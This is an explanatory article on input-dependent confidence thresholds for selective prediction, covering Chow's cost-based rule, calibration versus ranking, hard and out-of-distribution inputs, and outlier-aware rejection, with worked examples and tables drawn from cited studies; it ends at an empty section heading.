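# Confidence thresholds that depend on the input: stricter cut-offs for hard or unfamiliar cases

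## What does a confidence threshold do?

Software that reads documents or sorts messages usually gives each answer a confidence score, most often a number between 0 and 1. A confidence threshold is the minimum score at which the system acts on its answer. If the score is lower, the system abstains, meaning it gives no automatic answer and passes the case to a person or a fallback. The threshold is usually global, meaning it is the same for every input. An input-dependent threshold instead changes with features of the input. For example, it might rise when a document is badly scanned or comes from an unknown sender.

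A confidence threshold determines which of a system's outputs are used automatically and which a person checks first. In two invented cases at the same company, the cut-off is 0.95. An extraction system reads the total on a supplier's invoice as 1,284.50 with a score of 0.97, so the figure goes into the payment run unchecked. If the invoice really said 7,284.50, the company underpays and finds out when the supplier complains. At the support desk, a classifier assigns a customer's message to the billing department with a score of 0.88, so a member of staff reads the message and picks the department by hand. If the message did belong to billing, that person has spent a minute confirming a correct answer. A higher cut-off prevents some wrong payments but adds some unnecessary reading.

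### Coverage and selective risk

Researchers call this selective prediction: prediction by a system that answers some inputs and abstains on the rest. Two quantities describe how it performs. Coverage is the share of inputs that the system answers automatically, and selective risk is the error rate among those inputs. For a cut-off τ, in the notation of Varshney, Mishra and Baral (2022), in *Investigating Selective Prediction Approaches Across Several Tasks*, lightly simplified:

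coverage(τ) = (answers with score above τ) / (all inputs)

selective risk(τ) = (wrong answers with score above τ) / (answers with score above τ)

Here, a score exactly at the cut-off counts as above it, though this is only a convention. Plotting selective risk against coverage, with one point for each cut-off, gives the risk-coverage curve.

Real counts make the curve easier to picture. Brom and Weigang (2026), in *Confidence Is Not a Promise*, tested Jev, a commercial model that chooses among options supplied with each request and returns a probability for every option. On 1,000 short user requests in Portuguese, with five possible intents each, it made 53 errors. Their counts at three cut-offs yield these points on its curve:

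| Cut-off | Coverage | Errors let through | Selective risk | Cases for review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 53 | 5.3% | 0 |
| A low one, fitted to the data | 97.2% | 39 | 4.0% | 28 |
| 0.97 | 81.9% | 6 | 0.7% | 181 |
| 1.00 | 72.8% | 4 | 0.5% | 272 |

The number of errors caught per review falls steadily. The first 28 reviews catch 14 errors, or one for every two reviews. The next 153 catch 33, or one for every four to five reviews. The last 91 catch only two.

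The best possible curve comes from a perfect ordering, which accepts every right answer before any wrong one. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) measures real systems against this ordering. A perfect ordering of Jev's answers would automate 94.7% of the requests with no errors. With the actual score, automating 72.8% of them still lets four errors through.

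### Chow's rule

A curve shows the available options but not which one to choose. The engineer C. K. Chow solved this problem in 1957 for machines that read magnetic-ink characters on bank checks, and put the solution in its current form in 1970. *Machine Recognition of Patterns* (Agrawala, 1977) reprints both papers. Chow started by giving every outcome a number for how bad it is.

Let p be the chance that the system's answer is right. Let a wrong automatic answer cost E and a review cost R, and let a right automatic answer cost nothing. Acting on the answer then costs (1 − p) × E on average, while sending the case to a person costs R whatever the answer was. Acting is the cheaper choice, or at least no dearer, when

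(1 − p) × E ≤ R, which rearranges to p ≥ 1 − R/E.

This is Chow's rule. If a wrong answer costs as much as 20 reviews, so that E = 20 and R = 1, the cut-off is 1 − 1/20 = 0.95. Assuming the scores are accurate, acting on the invoice total costs 0.03 × 20 = 0.6 on average, which is less than the cost of a review. Acting on the support ticket costs 0.12 × 20 = 2.4 on average, so a person should read it. The cut-off depends only on the ratio of the two costs. If a misrouted ticket cost only as much as five reviews, the cut-off would drop to 0.80 and the same ticket would be routed automatically.

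Chow's own version is slightly more general because it allows a penalty C for a right answer. The cut-off is then 1 − t, where t = (R − C)/(E − C). Reviewers also make mistakes, so R has to account for those mistakes.

Under the rule in the 1970 paper, every accepted answer has a chance of error of at most t, so selective risk cannot exceed t. It is normally lower, because most accepted answers are well above the cut-off, so a cut-off of 0.95 will normally give an error rate below 5%. The paper also implies that, at Chow's cut-off, preventing one more error takes 1/t further reviews, here 20, which together cost as much as the error. Jev's counts fit this. With E = 20 and R = 1, the four rows of the table cost 1,060, 808, 301 and 352, so the cut-off of 0.97 has the lowest cost of the four. Moving there from the low cut-off takes under five further reviews per error prevented, and moving from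 0.97 to 1.00 takes about 45.

Many organisations cannot say what an error costs, and may prefer to fix the error rate they will tolerate or the share of cases their staff can review. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021) proves that the same kind of rule is optimal whether the goal is to minimise cost, maximise coverage under a cap on selective risk, or minimise selective risk under a floor on coverage. The rule accepts an answer when the expected loss from acting on it is below a threshold, whose value depends on the goal. Cases exactly at the threshold may be decided by a coin toss.

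Chow's rule, applied as a single cut-off on the confidence score, assumes that the score is the true chance of being right and that the costs are the same for every input. Either assumption can fail. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) showed that the rule is no longer optimal when the probability estimates contain errors. *Post-Calibration Reliability Reranking of Relevance Decisions via Label-wise Monotone Projection* (2026) points out that answers with equal calibrated scores may still differ in risk. Costs can also differ between inputs, since a wrong bank account number costs more than a wrong postcode.

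The assumption about the score is a little milder than it sounds. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) observes that the decision depends only on whether the true chance is above or below the cut-off. With a cut-off of 0.80, true chances of 0.88 and 0.96 lead to the same decision.

### Calibration and ranking

A score is calibrated when answers given with score 0.9 are right 90% of the time, and so on for every value. Calibration describes groups of answers and doesn't guarantee that any single one is right. For example, four of the 728 answers to which Jev gave a probability of 1.00 (rounded to two decimals) were wrong. The common summary of calibration is the expected calibration error, where zero is perfect. To compute it, one sorts the answers into bins by score, takes the gap between the average score and the share of right answers in each bin,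 and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its size.

The AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. A value of 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. It depends only on the order of the scores. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) relies on it for that reason, because language models' self-reported confidence is often on the wrong scale.

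A score can do well on one measure and badly on the other. Imagine 100 answers, 90 right and 10 wrong, and three ways of scoring them:

| Score | On right answers | On wrong answers | Average calibration gap | AUROC | Effect of a 0.95 cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 | 0.5 | All 100 go to review |
| Too low | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.41 | 1 | All 100 go to review |
| Too high | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.105 | 1 | All 100 go out, 10 of them wrong |

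The flat score is perfectly calibrated but useless for choosing cases, since any cut-off accepts everything or nothing. The other two scores separate right answers from wrong ones perfectly, but Chow's cut-off of 0.95 is in the wrong place for both. This can be fixed by moving the cut-off to 0.55 for the low score and 0.97 for the high one, or by mapping the scores onto true frequencies and keeping 0.95. Neither fix helps the flat score. *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* (2026) gives the general result that a recalibration that preserves the order of the scores leaves the AUROC unchanged, apart from the handling of ties. Rabanser and Papernot conclude that such recalibration, often promoted as a way to improve selective prediction, does little for the risk-coverage curve.

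Calibration and ranking can also vary separately in real models. One version of Laya, an open model that Brom and Weigang compared with Jev, had a calibration error of 0.232 on English requests but a respectable AUROC of 0.884. Its scores were too low, and temperature scaling, which rescales them with a single fitted number, cut the calibration error to 0.022. In *Decision and System One models in rheumatology* (2026), a test on medical questions, Microsoft-Decision-1 was markedly overconfident, with a calibration error of 0.331, but still reached an AUROC of 0.811. Brom and Weigang also cite work on Indonesian regional languages in which Jev got worse at ranking its own errors even though its calibration error did not grow.

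How well a model's confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones can also depend on when the model gives it. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) compared the confidence that language models gave before and after working through a problem. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 in mathematics, the AUROC was 0.500 beforehand, which is no better than chance, and 0.791 afterwards.

When a model's scores are too low, a confidence threshold sends too many correct answers to review. GPT-6 Luna's probabilities understated its accuracy on the rheumatology questions, and a cut-off of 0.90 sent 37 Spanish answers (three wrong) and 45 English answers (four wrong) to review. Scores that are too high let errors through, which can do much more harm. Brom and Weigang applied Chow's cut-off to the overconfident multilingual version of Laya on the Portuguese requests, assuming that one error is as bad as 100 reviews. The average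 loss was equivalent to 3.04 reviews per request, about three times the loss from having people review every request. Temperature scaling reduced it to 1.28, which was still worse than having people review everything.

### Hard inputs and unfamiliar inputs

An input may call for caution because it is hard or because it is out-of-distribution. A hard input is of a familiar kind but ambiguous or illegible. An out-of-distribution input, such as an invoice in a layout new to the system, comes from a different source than the training data. In *Classification with Reject Option*, Hallberg Szabadváry, Löfström and colleagues (2025) call abstaining in the first case ambiguity rejection and in the second novelty rejection. They trace ambiguity to overlapping classes and mislabelled training examples, and novelty to rare inputs or a change in the data since training.

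Chow's 1970 paper, included in Agrawala's volume, gives an example of cases that are hard but not unfamiliar. Two kinds of pattern are equally common. Measurements of the first are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and measurements of the second evenly between 0.5 and 2.5. Between 0.5 and 1 both kinds occur, the first twice as often, so the best possible guess there is right two times in three, however much training data is available. This overlap contains three eighths of all cases, and guessing in it produces errors on one eighth of all cases. Preventing one error therefore takes three reviews, and review is worthwhile only if avoiding an error is worth more than the effort of three reviews. A support ticket that reads "I was charged twice and now I can't log in" is similarly ambiguous if the desk insists on a single department. Better information, such as a fresh scan or a question to the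 customer, would help in such cases, and so would broader categories.

An unfamiliar, or out-of-distribution, input is not necessarily difficult. A crisp invoice from a new supplier, with the word "Total" printed beside the amount, may be as easy to read as any other. But nobody has checked how often a score of 0.97 is correct on invoices like it, as they have for familiar layouts. An input can be hard, out-of-distribution, both or neither. A smudged invoice in a familiar layout may only be hard, while a faxed, handwritten invoice in a new layout is both.

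Unfamiliar inputs raise the error rate on average, but the size of the increase varies widely. Varshney and colleagues measured the area under the risk-coverage curve, which averages selective risk over all levels of coverage. For a model trained on one collection of reading-comprehension questions, this area rose from about 7% on familiar questions to 47% on other collections. For a model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, it rose from about 5% to 16%. They also note that models answer a significant fraction of out-of-distribution inputs correctly, so abstaining on all of them would be too conservative.

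Some methods distinguish ambiguous cases from novel ones. Conformal prediction, which Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues use, tries each possible label on a new case and keeps those that would make the case look reasonably typical of earlier ones. When there are two possible labels, a case that keeps both is ambiguous, and a case that keeps neither is novel. The more common score, the largest of a model's class probabilities, cannot make this distinction because those probabilities must add up to one even when no label fits.

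## When is one threshold for all inputs enough?

One threshold is the best possible rule if Chow's two assumptions hold: the score is the true chance of being right, given everything the system can observe about the input, and wrong answers and abstentions each do the same amount of harm on every input. A stricter threshold for hard inputs then makes decisions worse overall. Varying the threshold can make sense if the same score means different things on different kinds of input, if errors do more harm on some inputs, or if an organisation has promised a separate error limit for each group.

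### Counting difficulty twice

A good confidence score is already lower on a smudged invoice than on a clean one, so a stricter cut-off for smudged invoices counts the smudge twice. Suppose a system gives the total on a smudged invoice a score of 0.96, and this is the true chance that the total is right. If an error costs as much as 20 reviews, Chow's cut-off is 0.95 and the system acts on the total, at an average cost of 0.04 × 20 = 0.8 reviews. If the company raises the cut-off for smudged invoices to 0.98, it pays for a whole review to avoid an average loss of 0.8 reviews.

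We can see the mistake even without considering costs. Suppose 1,000 totals from clean invoices score 0.955 and 1,000 from smudged ones score 0.975. With cut-offs of 0.95 for clean invoices and 0.98 for smudged ones, the system accepts the clean totals and sends the smudged ones to review. Reviewing the clean totals and accepting the smudged ones would take staff the same amount of work and reduce the expected number of errors let through from 45 to 25.

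The optimal rule of Franc and colleagues needs only a score that ranks inputs by expected loss, which they call a proper uncertainty score. For example, the rule in *A Connection Between Learning to Reject and Bhattacharyya Divergences* (2025) puts a threshold on a ratio of two probability densities, yet it accepts the same inputs as Chow's rule because the ratio falls whenever the expected loss rises.

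The objection holds only if the score is accurate for each kind of input, and calibration doesn't guarantee that because it holds only on average. For example, 1,000 totals might each have a score of 0.96. If the 900 from clean invoices are right 97% of the time and the 100 from smudged ones are right 87% of the time, then 96% are right overall and the score is calibrated. But acting on a smudged total has an expected loss of 0.13 × 20 = 2.6 reviews, more than the one review needed to check it, so a person should check it.

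### The same score can mean different things

In a classic study, *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift* (2020), Kamath, Jia and Liang trained BERT, an early language model, on SQuAD, a large collection of questions whose answers are short stretches of a given passage. They then tested it on 4,000 SQuAD questions mixed with 4,000 from one of five other collections, which included news articles, trivia and web search results. BERT answered 81% of the SQuAD questions correctly, but only 18% to 48% of those from the other collections.

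BERT's probabilities were lower on the unfamiliar questions, but still too high. When it gave an answer a probability of 0.6, the answer was right about 80% of the time on SQuAD and 45% of the time on the other collections. Part of this difference arose because the SQuAD test accepted several wordings of an answer, while the training data gave only one, which made BERT look underconfident on SQuAD. When Kamath and colleagues accepted only one wording, BERT was well calibrated on SQuAD but still overconfident on the other collections.

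Their remedy was a correctness model, a second model trained to predict whether the first model's answer is right. It looked at seven numbers: BERT's five highest probabilities, the length of the passage and the length of the answer. They trained it on 1,600 SQuAD questions and 1,600 questions from another of the five collections, which stood for unfamiliar questions that a developer could foresee. The collection in the test stood for those that nobody foresaw. Averaged over all 20 pairings, this table shows how many questions the system could answer at a given accuracy:

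| Score used for abstaining | Coverage at 80% accuracy | Coverage at 90% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| BERT's top probability | 48.2% | 21.1% |
| Correctness model trained on SQuAD only | 53.7% | 26.7% |
| Correctness model trained on both | 56.1% | 29.4% |
| Outlier detector | 37.9% | 14.3% |
| Best possible | 74.9% | 66.6% |

The last row assumes a perfect ordering. BERT was right on about 59.9% of the mixture, so a system that accepted all those answers, and then wrong ones until they made up 20% of the accepted answers, would cover 59.9/0.8 = 74.9%. The correctness model closed a little under a third of the gap to that maximum.

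The outlier detector used the same seven numbers but estimated only whether a question came from SQuAD. It did worse than BERT's own probability, because BERT gets many unfamiliar questions right and some familiar ones wrong. Novelty is therefore a poor substitute for a confidence score, though it can help correct one. The correctness model's coverage at 80% accuracy fell to 51.7% without passage length, which differs greatly between the collections, and to 24.6% without BERT's probabilities.

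The correctness model had almost no advantage over the raw probability when the test questions all came from SQuAD or all came from an unfamiliar collection. If every input's score is too high by a similar amount, the order of the inputs doesn't change. But when only some scores are inflated, those inputs can rank above others that are more likely to be answered correctly, and so pass the cut-off in their place.

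Kamath and colleagues also tried using the extra data to train BERT itself. Adding 2,000 foreseeable questions to its training data gave 51.8% coverage at 80% accuracy, less than the correctness model achieved. But when they had labelled questions from the same collection as the test questions, retraining BERT on them worked better than using a correctness model. Correcting the score is therefore most useful for kinds of input that the developer has no labelled examples of yet.

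Later work was less encouraging. Varshney and colleagues compared several methods on 17 datasets and found that none consistently and considerably beat the top probability. Correctness models helped slightly on familiar data and negligibly on unfamiliar data, and made results worse on deliberately tricky examples. However, the researchers trained these models only on familiar data, and scored each unfamiliar dataset separately instead of mixing it with familiar questions. Kamath and colleagues had also found almost no gain on unmixed data, so the two studies conflict less than they seem to. *Towards Better Selective Classification*, from the research institute RBC Borealis, attributes the success of several purpose-built abstention methods to better underlying classifiers, and reports that selecting by the classifier's ordinary scores worked better at every level of coverage.

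The clearest gain that Varshney and colleagues saw came from differences in one model's accuracy across the labels it predicted. The model decided whether a sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. It was right 94% of the time when it answered "follows", 91% for "contradicts" and 76% for "neither". A correctness model could use these differences because it took the predicted label as an input. A separate threshold for each predicted label can do a similar job. *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) credits Fumera and colleagues with proposing such class-related thresholds for classifiers with badly estimated probabilities.

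### Some errors cost more than others

A wrong bank account number can send a payment to a stranger, while a wrong phone number on the same form may cause only one failed call. Suppose the first error is as bad as 200 reviews and the second as bad as four. Chow's cut-off is then 1 − 1/200 = 0.995 for the account number and 1 − 1/4 = 0.75 for the phone number, even if the confidence score equals the true probability of being correct for both. Both cut-offs come from the condition (1 − p) × E ≤ R, where p is the confidence, E is the loss from an error and R is the loss from a review. One limit on expected loss is therefore enough for both fields, although their confidence cut-offs differ.

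Costs can also depend on the answer. Wrongly clearing a fraudulent payment does more damage than wrongly stopping a genuine one, so a payment filter should require more confidence to clear a payment than to stop it. *What are the Differences between Bayesian Classifiers and Mutual-Information Classifiers?* (2011) derives formulas for the two thresholds in this case from the costs of each kind of error and each kind of rejection.

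None of this is a reason to be stricter with inputs just because they are hard. An error in a smudged phone number does no more harm than an error in a clear one. Difficulty can even lower the cut-off, because hard cases often take longer to review. If a handwritten page takes three times as long to check as a printed one, and an error is as bad as having to check 20 printed pages, the cut-off falls from 0.95 for printed pages to 1 − 3/20 = 0.85 for handwritten ones.

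### A separate error limit for each group

An organisation may promise that errors will stay below some limit for every group of inputs, such as every language or every supplier. A global threshold can break that promise even if the score is perfectly accurate. Suppose there are 1,000 familiar and 1,000 hard inputs, and that every score is either 0.99 or 0.91. Of the familiar inputs, 90% score 0.99 and 10% score 0.91. The hard inputs are split evenly. With a cut-off of 0.90, the system accepts everything, and the error rates are:

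familiar: 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 9% = 1.8%

hard: 0.5 × 1% + 0.5 × 9% = 5%

If the limit is 2% in each group, the familiar inputs can all go through. Among the hard inputs, the system can accept everything that scores 0.99 but only one in seven of those that score 0.91, chosen at random. If the rule has to be a plain cut-off, it must reject all of the latter. The table compares this with a 2% limit on the two groups together, with random choice among the inputs that score 0.91:

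| Policy | Familiar accepted | Familiar error rate | Hard accepted | Hard error rate | Total accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cut-off of 0.90 | 1,000 | 1.8% | 1,000 | 5.0% | 2,000 |
| 2% limit overall | 933 | 1.3% | 667 | 3.0% | 1,600 |
| 2% limit in each group | 1,000 | 1.8% | 571 | 2.0% | 1,571 |

When each group has its own error limit, reviewers receive most of the hard inputs that score 0.91, while familiar inputs with the same score are accepted without review, even though the model is right 91% of the time on both. The system accepts 29 fewer inputs than the overall limit would allow, and in return the organisation gets a guaranteed limit on the hard group's error rate. Whether this is worthwhile depends on who is in the hard group. For example, a customer whose language falls into that group gains little from a low average error rate across all languages.

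Organisations can also limit how many cases they send to review. The method in *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) separately caps the share of each class that the system may reject. Such a cap has the opposite effect to an error limit, because it forces the system to accept more of a difficult class.

Raising the global threshold does not reliably protect the weaker group. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020) found that abstaining more often raised average accuracy but could widen the differences between groups, and in some cases lowered accuracy in the worst group. The risk was greatest when the model relied on a spurious correlation, a pattern that holds for most of the data but not for that group. For example, an extraction model might learn that the largest number on an invoice is the total. If one supplier prints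 a long customer number on every invoice, the model may be most confident when it is wrong, and a higher cut-off, whether global or only for this supplier, would remove correct answers first. When models were trained to be about equally accurate in every group, the paper found that abstention improved accuracy in all of them.

### A varying threshold is a fixed threshold on a better score

When the same score means different things, there are two apparent remedies. One can keep the score and vary the threshold, or correct the score and keep the threshold. Invented figures for invoices from known and new suppliers show that these are the same thing:

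| Raw score | Right on known suppliers | Right on new suppliers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 94% | 80% |
| 0.95 | 97% | 90% |
| 0.98 | 99% | 96% |

Suppose the company wants every accepted answer to have at least a 95% chance of being right. It can set the cut-off at 0.95 for known suppliers and 0.98 for new ones, or it can replace each raw score with the percentage in the table and accept everything at 95% or above. Either way, the system accepts known suppliers' invoices that score 0.95 or 0.98 and new suppliers' invoices that score 0.98. No single cut-off on the raw score does this. A cut-off of 0.95 accepts answers for new suppliers that are right only 90% of the time, and 0.98 sends answers for known suppliers to review that are right 97% of the time.

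Let s be the raw score and z the other features of the input, such as whether the supplier is new. Let c(s, z) be the chance that an answer with that score and those features is right, and let t be the chance the company requires. Assume that, for each z, c(s, z) rises with s. Define the threshold τ(z) as the lowest score at which c(s, z) reaches t.

- If s ≥ τ(z), then c(s, z) ≥ c(τ(z), z) ≥ t, so the corrected probability passes.
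- If s < τ(z), then c(s, z) < t, because τ(z) is the lowest score that reaches t.

So "s ≥ τ(z)" and "c(s, z) ≥ t" accept exactly the same inputs. If no score gives a chance of at least t for some z, every input of that kind goes to review. The equivalence depends on the assumption that the chance rises with the score. That assumption fails for the supplier with the long customer numbers, where no minimum score can select the right answers.

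A varying threshold therefore helps only to the extent that z adds information to the raw score s. If s already accounts for z, then c(s, z) is the same for every z, and so is τ(z). If a company corrects the score for novelty and also raises the threshold for novel inputs, it counts novelty twice.

The equivalence can also be used to check thresholds set by hand. If errors and reviews cost the same in all groups, answers that only just pass should be right equally often in each group. Suppose they are right 97% of the time for known suppliers and 90% for new ones. The company can then lower the first cut-off and raise the second, and get fewer errors from the same number of reviews. If costs differ between inputs, the condition becomes (1 − c(s, z)) × E ≤ R, where E and R can vary with the input. The equivalence doesn't cover a separate limit for each group, since such a limit can require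 different decisions on two inputs that have the same costs and whose answers are equally likely to be right.

The two remedies accept the same inputs, but the corrected score is easier to maintain. When the cost of an error changes, the company adjusts one threshold rather than a table entry for every kind of input. Staff may still find a table easier to read and question.

### Rescaling and reordering

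The correction has to use information beyond the raw score. Rabanser and Papernot explain that recalibration cannot help if it preserves the order of the scores. For example, the cut-off for 80% coverage changes, but the model still accepts the same inputs, so the error rate stays the same.

Temperature scaling is a partial exception. It divides the model's raw outputs by one number, the temperature, before converting them to probabilities. With more than two possible answers, this can change how inputs rank by confidence. In Rabanser and Papernot's example, one input has two moderately strong rivals to the top answer, and another has one very close rival and one remote one. Their top probabilities are 0.576 and 0.512. With a temperature of 3, these become 0.411 and 0.428, so the second input now ranks higher. Rabanser and Papernot consider such swaps too rare to matter much. However, *What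 Can We Learn From The Selective Prediction And Uncertainty Estimation Performance* (2023), a comparison of 523 image classifiers, found that temperature scaling improved the AUROC of some models, though not necessarily of those whose calibration it improved.

Rabanser and Papernot measure how far a system falls short of a perfect ordering. If the model is right on a share a of all inputs, a perfect ordering gives an accuracy of 1 up to a coverage of a, and of a/c at any higher coverage c. The gap at coverage c is this best accuracy minus the actual accuracy of the accepted answers. The paper bounds the gap by the sum of five terms:

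| Term | What it measures | What reduces it |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguity | How often even the best possible guess is wrong on the accepted inputs | Little, though cleaner labels can help |
| Model weakness | How far the model falls short of the best possible guess on those inputs | A larger or better model |
| Ranking error | Accuracy lost by accepting the wrong inputs | A score that uses more information |
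| Sampling error | Chance variation in a finite test set | More test data |
| Other | Imperfect training and changes in the data | Better training, adaptation to the new data |

Ranking error is the term that a varying threshold can reduce. For a given coverage, it is the average chance of being right on the inputs a perfect ranking would accept, minus the average for the inputs the system does accept. In the table of suppliers, it is the loss from accepting new suppliers' invoices at 90% while sending known suppliers' invoices at 97% to review.

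The decomposition is more useful as a list of possible causes of the gap than as an account of how much each one contributes. Two of its five terms, ambiguity and model weakness, as described here, already add up to the whole selective risk, and the gap can never exceed that. Rabanser and Papernot also warn that the terms interact, since a larger model often ranks its answers better too.

Their experiments tested whether better calibration closes the gap. They trained three networks of different sizes on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 categories, and compared four ways of scoring. Rabanser's thesis, *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025), gives the figures, in which the gap is an average over all levels of coverage:

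| Score | Small network: gap | Small network: calibration error | ResNet-18: gap | ResNet-18: calibration error | WideResNet-50: gap | WideResNet-50: calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top probability | 0.086 | 0.142 | 0.033 | 0.052 | 0.031 | 0.066 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.085 | 0.008 | 0.033 | 0.045 | 0.032 | 0.050 |
| Self-adaptive training | 0.081 | 0.116 | 0.028 | 0.034 | 0.028 | 0.046 |
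| Average of five networks | 0.065 | 0.019 | 0.026 | 0.026 | 0.026 | 0.030 |

For the small network, temperature scaling removed almost all of the calibration error but barely narrowed the gap. Self-adaptive training, which relabels uncertain examples as the network learns, narrowed it slightly. Averaging five separately trained networks narrowed it most, but averaging also changes some answers, so better ranking may not explain the whole gain. Replacing the small network with ResNet-18 narrowed the gap more than any change of score did.

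The thesis recommends some methods that rescale each class separately, because they can reorder the inputs. The new order may not be better, however, and the later paper advises against these methods, citing evidence that they consistently lower the AUROC.

Rabanser and Papernot also tested whether a classifier's internal features hold information about its errors that the raw score lacks, by training a second small network to predict the errors from those features. On CIFAR-100, this network predicted errors better than the top probability did, with or without temperature scaling, but it added little to the average of five networks. On CIFAR-10, an easier collection with ten categories, it added little to any of the scores. Where such a network adds nothing to the score, a threshold that varies with the same features won't help either.

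Hard inputs can leave a large gap that no threshold will close. The paper sorted questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for language models, using agreement between people and models as a sign of clarity. For a small version of Google's open model Gemma 3, the gap was 0.018 on the clearest quarter and 0.316 on the least clear.

Changes in the data widen the gap too. For a classifier tested on CIFAR-10 images, the gap grew from 0.004 on clean images to 0.106 on those with the most severe noise, blur, fog and similar damage. It also widened for a cancer detector on tissue images from a different hospital system. Each test on damaged images used a single level of severity, so a threshold that rose with severity would have been one higher threshold for every image in that test. It could have reduced errors by accepting fewer images, but without improving the order in which the system accepted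 them.

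## How much stricter should the threshold be for an unfamiliar input?

How much the threshold should rise for an unfamiliar input depends on how likely the system is to get it wrong and how serious the error would be. The calculation is simplest for outliers, defined here as inputs for which every answer the system can give is wrong. A delivery note sent to a system that reads invoices is an outlier, because it has no invoice total to extract. An invoice in a new layout is also unfamiliar, but it has a right answer, so a smaller increase in the threshold is enough.

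### The best rule when some inputs are outliers

Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues (2023), in *Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection*, derived the best possible rule for a mixture of familiar inputs and outliers. They put a cost on three mistakes:

- rejecting a familiar input costs c_in
- accepting an outlier costs c_out
- accepting a wrong answer to a familiar input costs 1 − c_in − c_out

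The costs add up to 1 because only their ratios matter. The total loss is

The overall loss is (1 − c_in − c_out) × (share of familiar inputs accepted with a wrong answer) + c_in × (share of familiar inputs rejected) + c_out × (share of outliers accepted).

Each share is a fraction of its own group, so c_out has to reflect both how common outliers are and how much harm each one does.

The rule needs two numbers for each input. One is p, the chance that the system's top answer is right if the input is familiar. The other is ρ (rho), the density of such inputs among outliers divided by their density among familiar inputs. If documents like the one at hand make up 2% of familiar inputs and 1% of outliers, ρ is 0.5. The system should reject the input when

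(1 − c_in − c_out) × (1 − p) + c_out × ρ > c_in.

The total loss is a sum over inputs, so the two choices can be compared one input at a time. Let f_in and f_out be the densities of familiar inputs and outliers at that input. Rejecting it adds c_in × f_in to the loss. Accepting it adds (1 − c_in − c_out) × f_in × (1 − p) for the risk of a wrong answer, plus c_out × f_out for the risk of an outlier. Rejecting is better when accepting would add more, and dividing both sides of that inequality by f_in gives the rule. If f_in is zero, no familiar input looks like this one, so rejecting it adds nothing to the loss.

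Solving for p gives a cut-off that rises in a straight line with ρ. The system accepts when

p ≥ 1 − (c_in − c_out × ρ) / (1 − c_in − c_out).

If c_in and c_out are both 0.1, the penalty for a wrong answer to a familiar input is 0.8, eight times the penalty for an unnecessary review, and the cut-off is 0.875 + 0.125 × ρ.

These costs fit a company where any error is as bad as eight reviews and one input in eight is an outlier. Accepting an outlier then costs seven reviews more than rejecting it, but there are seven familiar inputs for every outlier, so c_out comes out equal to c_in. The chance that an input is familiar is 1/(1 + ρ/7), which gives this table:

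| ρ | Chance that the input is familiar | Cut-off on p |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0.875 |
| 0.5 | 93.3% | 0.9375 |
| 0.8 | 89.7% | 0.975 |
| 1 | 87.5% | 1 |
| Above 1 | Below 87.5% | None, everything goes to review |

In every row that has a cut-off, the cut-off times the chance that the input is familiar equals 0.875, which is Chow's cut-off when an error is as bad as eight reviews. The rule for outliers is therefore Chow's rule applied to a corrected probability, which is p times the chance that the input is familiar. As before, varying the threshold on p is equivalent to using a fixed threshold on a better score.

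The increase also depends on how common outliers are. If only one input in sixteen were an outlier, the cut-off at ρ = 0.8 would be 0.922 instead of 0.975, and the system could accept its most confident answers up to a ρ of about 2.1.

Two simpler rules are special cases. If accepting an outlier carries no penalty, then c_out = 0 and the system rejects when 1 − p > c_in/(1 − c_in), which is Chow's rule. If wrong answers to familiar inputs carry no penalty, then c_in + c_out = 1 and the system rejects when ρ > c_in/(1 − c_in), which is pure outlier detection and ignores confidence.

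A company can also set a review budget and specify only how much worse it is to accept an outlier than to make an ordinary error. It can then search over a single number to find the version of the rule that fits the budget.

### When high confidence is a bad sign

Without ρ, the top probability can be worse than useless. Suppose a support desk's classifier knows two departments, billing and technical, and customers start to send requests to delete their data, which belong to neither. The classifier's probabilities cover only the two departments it knows, so even at best they equal the true chances divided by the chance that the ticket is not a deletion request:

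| | Billing | Technical | Deletion request | Classifier's top probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ticket A | 50% | 40% | 10% | 0.50/0.90 = 0.56 |
| Ticket B | 19% | 1% | 80% | 0.19/0.20 = 0.95 |

If the desk only wants to catch deletion requests, it should review ticket B and let ticket A through. A cut-off of 0.90 on the top probability does the opposite, and no other cut-off gets both tickets right.

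Narasimhan and colleagues prove that in this setting the best rule rejects an input when its top probability is above a threshold, rather than below it. Each input's threshold is the true chance of its most likely known label divided by 1 − t, where t is the highest acceptable chance that the input belongs to the unknown category. With t = 0.5, the rule rejects ticket B, because its top probability of 0.95 is above its threshold of 0.19/0.5 = 0.38. It accepts ticket A, whose top probability of 0.56 is below its threshold of 0.50/0.5 = 1.

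This doesn't make low confidence a good sign of an unfamiliar input in general, because the threshold depends on a true probability that the classifier cannot know. The top probability doesn't contain that information. If nine known categories are equally likely, the top probability is 1/9 whether the chance of an unknown tenth category is 1% or 99%. The largest raw output and the margin between the two highest probabilities can fail for the same reason.

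Liang, Peng and Sun (2024) found something similar in *Selective Classification Under Distribution Shifts*. They tested EVA, an accurate classifier for ImageNet (a large collection of photographs in 1,000 categories), on ImageNet photographs mixed with others that fit none of the categories. With the top probability and most other scores, a stricter cut-off did not keep reducing the error rate among accepted answers. As coverage approached zero, the error rate rose sharply, almost to its level with no cut-off, so many of the most confident answers must have been wrong. The margin between the two highest raw outputs did not have this problem, so it was a better score in this test, though it can fail in theory.

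### Estimating ρ

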